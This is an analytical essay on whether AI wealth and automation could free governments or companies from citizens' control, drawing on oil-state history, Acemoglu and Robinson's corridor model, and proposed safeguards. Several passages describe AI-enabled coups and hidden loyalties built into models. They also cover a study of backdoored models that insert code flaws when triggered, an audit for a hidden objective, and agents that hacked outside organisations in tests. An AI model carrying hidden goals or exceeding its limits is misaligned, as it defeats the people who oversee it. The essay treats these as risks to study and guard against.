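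But Kuwait, despite its oil wealth, opened an elected parliament in 1963 that could question ministers and block laws, which is more than most of its neighbours allow. Emirs closed it from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it again and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

Kuwait's citizens still get free healthcare, cheap electricity and government jobs, so a government can look after people even when it hardly needs their work and they have little power to make it do so. This may be easier with only about 1.5 million citizens, and rulers elsewhere have been much less generous. Equatorial Guinea has exported large amounts of oil since the 1990s, but most of its people are still poor, and Teodoro Obiang, who seized power in 1979, remains president.

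### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's largest oil field was discovered in 1968, nine years after statehood. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund, which saves part of the oil revenue. Governor Jay Hammond wanted to pay residents some of the fund's earnings so that they would defend it against politicians who wanted to spend it. The first payment, in 1982, was $1,000 per resident.

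Two years earlier, Alaska had abolished its income tax. Hammond later called this a mistake, arguing that people who pay nothing towards a government have less reason to watch what it spends. His complaint is close to the rentier-state theory, but his dividend gave Alaskans another reason to pay attention. In 1999 politicians asked them whether the state could use some of the fund's earnings for its budget, and about 83% said no.

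Politicians still took some of the money when they needed it. Oil prices collapsed after 2014, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend needed the legislature's approval every year, like other spending, even though a law set the formula for it. In 2018 the legislature began to use the fund's earnings for the general budget too.

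Walker was unpopular by then and dropped his re-election campaign. Mike Dunleavy won that year after promising full dividends. As governor he tried to pay for them with deep cuts, including to the state university, and opponents collected signatures to remove him from office. The legislature kept the dividend below the old formula. In 2025 it was $1,000, the same as in 1982, although prices had more than tripled.

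Alaskans could punish politicians for cutting the dividend, but they could not get the money back. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, while legislators can spend the earnings by a simple majority vote. An AI dividend with the same legal status could shrink when people needed it most. However, the cuts also paid for schools and other services that Alaskans wanted, so a dividend that legislators could not cut would have caused problems too. Alaska is a good test of a dividend, but it provides only weak evidence about whether democracy survives without taxpayers, because Alaskans pay federal taxes and live under the US Constitution.

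### How far does the comparison apply to AI?

AI could resemble oil in the way that matters most to the theory, because a data centre, like an oil field, can earn a lot of money with few workers. Some differences between AI and oil make this less worrying than the history of oil, but at least one makes it more worrying.

Most oil dictatorships were dictatorships before they had oil money. AI income would go first to countries such as the United States, which are rich and already democratic. Ross saw no harm from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States, and Andersen and Ross note that other studies find no average effect on existing democracies. This is good evidence that a windfall alone does not destroy a strong democracy. But Norway is almost the only rich, old democracy in which oil became a very large part of public revenue, and even there people kept paying taxes.

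Democracy can also fail in individual oil-rich countries even if the average effect of oil is zero. Venezuela had elected governments from 1958, and many people considered it one of the most stable democracies in Latin America. President Hugo Chávez, elected in 1998, used high oil revenues to fund popular social programmes while he weakened the courts and other checks on his power. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, stayed in power through elections that were neither free nor fair. Forty years of elected government did not protect Venezuela's democracy, though the country was much poorer than today's leading AI countries and oil was not its only problem.

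Oil states also still need workers and soldiers. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike against the shah and shut down most of the country's production. The shah had a large army and years of oil money, but he left in January 1979, and his generals soon declared the army neutral. If AI could have run the oil fields and replaced the soldiers, he might have stayed in power. In this respect, the record of oil states may understate the danger from AI.

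Ownership is the most important difference. AI income would belong first to private companies, as most oil income did before the 1970s. Andersen and Ross find no clear harm to democracy from oil in that earlier period, but the oil companies were mostly foreign and took their profits out of the country. The owners of American AI companies mostly live in the United States, where they can finance campaigns and lobby Congress, so Standard Oil is a closer precedent than the Western companies in Kuwait.

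If Andersen and Ross are right about nationalisation, a government that took over AI companies, or taxed away most of their profits, would move towards the arrangement that helped dictators survive. This doesn't make public ownership a mistake. Norway's government also takes most of the profit from its oil and owns most of the country's largest oil company, but its parliament already controlled public spending when the money arrived, and Norwegians could vote out a government that misused it.

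## How could a government be strong enough to restrain capital and still answer to its citizens?

To restrain AI companies, even a parliament as firmly in control as Norway's may have to give its government new powers, most of which officials could also use for other purposes. Tax inspectors who can see how much work a data centre does for each customer, so that they can collect a levy on AI, can also find out which newspapers and opposition parties rely on it. A minister with the power to switch off dangerous models could use it against a rival's model in the week before an election. If the state takes over a developer, political leaders acquire systems that could replace the officials and soldiers who might have refused their orders.

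Denying the government these powers is also unsafe, because the owners would still have the same systems and nobody would be strong enough to stop them.

### The narrow corridor

In their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that freedom lasts only in a corridor between a state too weak to keep order or make powerful people obey the law and one so strong that it suppresses everyone else. In that corridor, the state and society are about equally strong, and each has to keep growing to match the other.

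Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, turn the idea into a formal model. The elite that runs the state builds up its capacity to tax and govern, while citizens build up their capacity to organise. Both kinds of capacity are useful in themselves, and each side also uses its own to compete for control of policy. Capacity is hard to build at first and easier above a certain level, since a tax office that has trained its first inspectors can add more with less effort. Small differences at the start can therefore lead countries to very different outcomes. Prussia's rulers came to dominate society, Montenegro's clans prevented almost any state from forming, and Switzerland developed a capable state that answered to its people.

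In the model, the state that shares power ends up with more capacity than the despotic one, because rulers who face no competition have less reason to keep building it. If that held for AI, a country would not have to choose between strength and accountability in the long run. But the result assumes that capacity takes a lot of effort to build. A government that could buy the equivalent of 10,000 tax inspectors as software might become very strong without bargaining with anyone.

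The same change can also help one country and harm another. Suppose a country is in the corridor when the strengths of its state and its society, each scored out of ten, are no more than three points apart. One country has a society at 6 and a state at 2, and another has a society at 6 and a state at 7. If AI adds three points to each state, the first country enters the corridor and the second leaves it. The second would stay inside if AI also added a point to its society.

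*The Narrow Corridor* is a broad reading of history that is hard to test. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) traces countries' paths using scores from language models. The United States ends up inside the corridor with a slightly stronger state, relative to society, than Britain's, while China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979. This matches the book, but the models were probably trained on the book or its many reviews, so the match adds little evidence. The study also muddles some of the history. It has the Congolese state peaking under Mobutu and collapsing around independence in 1960, but Mobutu did not seize power for good until 1965.

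In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. If companies and private groups adopt AI faster than the government does, they could create financial structures too complicated for officials to follow. If the government adopts it faster, it could watch every camera constantly and punish every minor offence. Their example of such enforcement is a 2022 recall of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police officers usually overlook this, but when software did it, regulators could see every case and demanded full compliance.

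Bullock and colleagues worry most about who would control an automated ministry. Thousands of officials now share a ministry's decisions, and many of them can delay or question an instruction. A single AI system could take over all this work, and a few people would direct it unless the government deliberately kept control divided. Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy technology, AI whose reasoning people can inspect, and human oversight of automated decisions. These measures would help a government that wants to stay within limits, but a government that doesn't could abandon them, and they give citizens little new power to object.

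### Coups with few conspirators

A coup is the quickest way out of the corridor. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that an army then buys in good faith. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

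Company executives might be the first to have unrestricted access to a new AI model, because developers use models internally before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have this access to their company's next system and gradually use it for their own purposes. A government that took over the company would remove the executive, but its own appointees would then have the same access.

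Nobody is known to have staged such a coup, so most of the evidence is indirect. Hidden behaviour is clearly possible on a small scale. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A hidden loyalty that survived years of military use and led robots to act together would be much harder to build, and nobody has demonstrated one.

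### Owner, customer and regulator

Leaders can also escape citizens' control without a coup if the government owns part of an AI company. A government that also relied on the company's models would have both financial and practical reasons to regulate it lightly. If a model then started giving voters flattering answers about ministers, the company's regulator, its biggest customer and one of its owners would all answer to those ministers.

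Nuclear power offers a precedent for separating an industry's regulator from its promoter, though Japan separated them only after a disaster. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear energy and judged whether reactors were safe, until Congress split it up in 1974. Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted the industry. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, a parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, and Japan set up a separate regulator in 2012.

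### Officials and owners together

Officials and owners may also decide that they have more to gain from each other than from the public. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, described how this might look. In this scenario, Americans still vote, but the parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by offering larger state payments. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what people read.

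In Russia, officials and owners formed such an alliance without AI. In 1995 the government, short of money, borrowed from a few bankers and pledged its shares in large oil and metal companies as security. It did not repay the loans, and the bankers got the companies cheaply. The next year, several of them helped finance President Boris Yeltsin's re-election. The alliance later became unequal. In 2003 Vladimir Putin's government arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the richest of the owners, and the state ended up with most of his oil company. The Russian public gained little control over the country's wealth at either stage.

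### A company or a government?

If someone has to control the most powerful AI, many writers would prefer a government. The Ash Center (2024) at Harvard argues that even a well-meaning company board cannot represent everyone the company's technology affects. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for government control in an extreme scenario, where AI improves itself so quickly that the first project to build AGI gains a decisive lead over every army and economy. Whoever directs that project would in effect govern the world.

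Forethought thinks governments should lead such a project because company rules were never designed for political power, while democratic government has at least been tried. A chief executive could outwit the board or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, it would answer to the largest shareholders, who are a small part of society. Forethought also expects the state to step in eventually whatever happens, and prefers a planned public project to a hasty seizure.

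But the same note gives a strong reason for caution: a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more force, can watch it and can take it over. A government project has no such authority above it. Moving AI from a company to the state would therefore replace an untested form of control with a tested one, but it would also remove the outside power that could intervene.

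Forethought proposes dividing control among several democracies, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Each would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted roughly by size, so that no country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population. The arrangement would expire after some years, and the members would then negotiate a new one. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, replaced its rules in this way. It began under interim rules in 1964, when the United States had about 61% of the votes, and the permanent rules that took effect in 1973 gave the United States a smaller share. However, the United States was only the leading member of a useful organisation, and a country that could dominate the world might not agree to renegotiate.

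Forethought says it holds these conclusions weakly. It claims only that the possibility of a world government counts in favour of a government project, not that such a project is better overall. The case for a government project is weaker if AI advances more slowly, because several companies and countries would then have similar systems, and a government could regulate the companies without running them.

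### Safeguards and what they replace

Most proposed safeguards try to recreate a check that exists today because governments need people. They differ in who could remove them.

| Safeguard | Check it would replace | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that refuse unlawful orders | Soldiers and officials who refuse | Anyone able to retrain or replace the systems |
| Several keys to automated forces | The need for many people to cooperate | Enough key holders together, or engineers who bypass the lock |
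| Outside auditors | Employees who notice abuses and report them | The company or ministry that gives them access |
| Emergency powers that expire | Rulers' need to ask for money and recruits | A legislative majority loyal to the leader |
| Wealth fund with a legal entitlement for each citizen | Wages that do not come from the state | Legislators, or voters if the constitution protects it |
| Widely spread ownership | Workers' bargaining power | Citizens who sell, managers who control the votes, a state that seizes shares |
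| AI tools for courts, journalists and legislators | People's ability to find out what rulers do | Whoever supplies the tools |

A machine can refuse unlawful orders only if it can identify them. After South Korea's president declared martial law, the Constitutional Court took four months to rule on his conduct and remove him, but an army of robots would have had to assess its orders within minutes. A narrower instruction, such as never to stop members of parliament from entering their building, would be much easier to follow and test. Today's systems already refuse many requests, but AI agents hacked outside organisations during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that developers cannot yet guarantee such limits. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic also show how a government might respond to a model that refuses orders.

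Giving several people keys divides control among them instead of relying on the machine's judgement. The organisation that manages the internet's address system protects its most important cryptographic key by requiring at least three of seven outside key holders to take part before anyone can use it. Control of an army might be divided among a parliament, a court and several regional governments, each holding a key.

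Requiring more keys makes an illegal order less likely to succeed, but it also makes a real defence more likely to fail. Suppose five people hold keys, and each has a 20% chance of supporting an illegal order. If any three can activate the forces, the order succeeds about 6% of the time. If four are needed, the figure falls below 1%. But suppose each holder also has a 10% chance of being unreachable or refusing during a real attack. The defence then fails about 1% of the time if three keys are required and about 8% if four are. These figures assume that the holders decide independently. If one president has appointed all five, an illegal order might succeed almost as easily as if there were a single key.

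Before an army buys an AI system, auditors could check it for hidden loyalties. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, four teams examined a model that the researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which could not study the model's inner workings or training data, did not. Auditors therefore need that access, which companies are reluctant to give, and independence from whoever pays them. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and collapsed the next year in one of the largest accounting frauds in American history. Under the White House accord, the AI companies choose their own auditors.

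Hadshar told Qureshi that audits could also shift power in the wrong direction. A well-meaning developer might secretly give its systems a shutdown mechanism in case a government used them to seize power. Auditors who found and removed it would make a company coup less likely but a government coup easier. Closer government supervision of AI companies has the same drawback. Letting auditors report to a court or parliament as well as to the ministry is a partial remedy, since it keeps the government from having sole control of their findings.

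Legislators have limited rulers' use of armies for centuries. After 1689 the English Parliament authorised military discipline for only about a year at a time, so a king who wanted to keep his army had to keep calling Parliament. A modern law could require an automated force to shut down unless legislators renewed its authorisation every few months.

How well legislators can check emergency powers depends heavily on what happens if they do nothing. Under a 1976 law, the US Congress could end a national emergency by a simple majority of both chambers. A Supreme Court decision in 1983 made such votes ineffective without the president's signature, and Congress changed the law to match. When both chambers voted in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution, and the emergency continued because his opponents lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override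 him. If emergencies had ended automatically after 30 days unless Congress renewed them, Trump would have needed a majority to keep his powers.

A citizen's right to payments from a public wealth fund can be weak if it exists only in ordinary law. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, paid into the American Social Security system for 19 years. The government deported him in 1956 because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his pension. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1960 by five votes to four, ruling that contributors do not own their future benefits. Ten years later the same court gave people on welfare the right to a hearing before officials could cut them off. Courts can protect a household from an official who wants to punish it, but they protect it less when the legislature has written the punishment into law. Constitutional protection would be stronger.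 Alaska gives it to its fund's principal but not to the dividend.

Spreading shares among citizens would leave less money in the state's hands, but it would not necessarily spread control. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's shares and controls about 61% of the votes, because his shares carry extra voting rights. Americans who own shares through retirement funds usually leave the voting to the fund's managers. To replace workers' bargaining power, citizens would need shares that carry votes they could actually use and that cannot be sold.

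Courts, journalists and legislators will probably need AI to keep up with automated ministries and companies. Hadshar considers such tools among the most promising safeguards, and she would give several branches of government access to the best systems. But detecting an abuse doesn't guarantee that officials will stop it. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose AI system identified fraudulent companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, yet officials often acted late or inconsistently because they had no clear procedure for following up. A court that relied on a tool from the company it was judging would have a more basic problem, because it couldn't be sure the tool was impartial. Hadshar also points out that software that helps citizens organise can help people plan a coup.

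### Can whoever commands the machines repeal the rules?

The same objection applies to every safeguard in the last column of the table. A president with enough force can dismiss the auditors, take the keys and rewrite the constitution, so the safeguards last only as long as he tolerates them.

This is true of existing constitutions too, and many have lasted anyway. Weingast (1997) explains why in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*. Rulers respect limits out of self-interest when they expect citizens to act together against a breach. But a ruler can harm one group and reward another for not helping it resist.

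Suppose the east and the west of a country each have 10 units of wealth. The president tries to take 4 from the west and give 1 of those to the east. The two sides can block this only if both resist, and a side that resists loses 1 unit whether or not it succeeds. The east ends up with 11 if it stays quiet and 9 if it helps the west resist, so it stays quiet. The west would have 5 if it resisted alone and 6 if it gave in, so it gives in.

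The result can change if the east thinks it may be next. Staying quiet now gains it 2, but it will lose 4 later if the president turns on it and the west refuses to help. If the east thinks this is more likely than not, it does better to join the west in resisting now. A president who expects both sides to resist won't take the money, so neither side has to resist.

Both sides also have to agree on what counts as a breach. One of Weingast's examples is England under James II. The Tories had supported the crown against their rivals, the Whigs, but James then moved against the Tories as well. The two parties joined forces to remove him in 1688. The Bill of Rights of 1689 listed things a king must not do, such as keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. When limits are written down, each group knows when to resist and can expect the others to do the same.

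The English parties could take for granted that joint resistance would work, and James's army did begin to desert him. AI makes that less certain. In the example, if automated forces could defeat both sides together, even the west would stop resisting once its chance of success fell below one in four. A clear constitution would not help then, because nobody could punish a breach even though everyone could see it.

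Weingast's argument is therefore a good reply to the objection only while enough people can still make a ruler fail. Some of the safeguards would preserve that ability for a smaller group. If a president needs keys from a parliament, a court and several state governors, those people can stop him by refusing, even if millions of protesters cannot. A small group can coordinate more easily than a whole population, but a president can also bribe or threaten it more easily. That is a reason to have different voters or institutions choose the key holders, and to make every use of a key public so each holder can see what the others have done.

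Clear limits also help most against sudden breaches, such as robots that keep operating after their authorisation has expired, because these are easy to recognise. In Hadshar's story about contented voters, the government never obviously breaks the rules, so the public may never agree that it is time to resist. Safeguards against such drift would have to set visible limits in advance, for example on what share of an army may be automated or how many ministries may depend on one company's models.

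### Before or after citizens lose leverage?

If safeguards depend on people being able to resist, it is safer to adopt them while many still can. Acemoglu and Robinson's model supports this. In the model, the longer a state has been despotic, the harder despotism is to escape, and citizens whose organisations have declined struggle to rebuild them. Legislators, generals and executives may also accept limits more readily now, while none of them knows who will control the most powerful AI systems.

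Waiting for a bad regime to collapse could be a poor plan. Hadshar notes that Nazi Germany lost a war and the Soviet Union fell behind richer rivals, but a single power that dominated the world through AI would have no rivals to defeat or outcompete it. She also thinks AI might one day enforce agreements permanently, which could let several powers divide the world and keep to the deal, though nobody knows whether this is technically possible.

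Moving early also has risks. Legislators who wrote detailed rules for automated armies in 2026 would be guessing about machines that don't exist, and a bad rule in a constitution is hard to remove. This is partly why Forethought wants interim arrangements, which would let people design permanent ones later with much better knowledge and the help of advanced AI. But an interim arrangement preserves that choice only if its members still have the power to insist on a new one when it expires.

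Some safeguards are more urgent than others. Parliament can adjust the tax on AI companies every year as wages and profits change, provided it still controls the tax office, but it may get only one chance to decide who commands an automated army. Rules on command also require the least knowledge of future technology, since "no one person may activate the force" means much the same for any kind of robot. Legislators could pass these rules now and let them take effect only when automated units reach a set share of the armed forces. If that never happened, the rules would do little harm.
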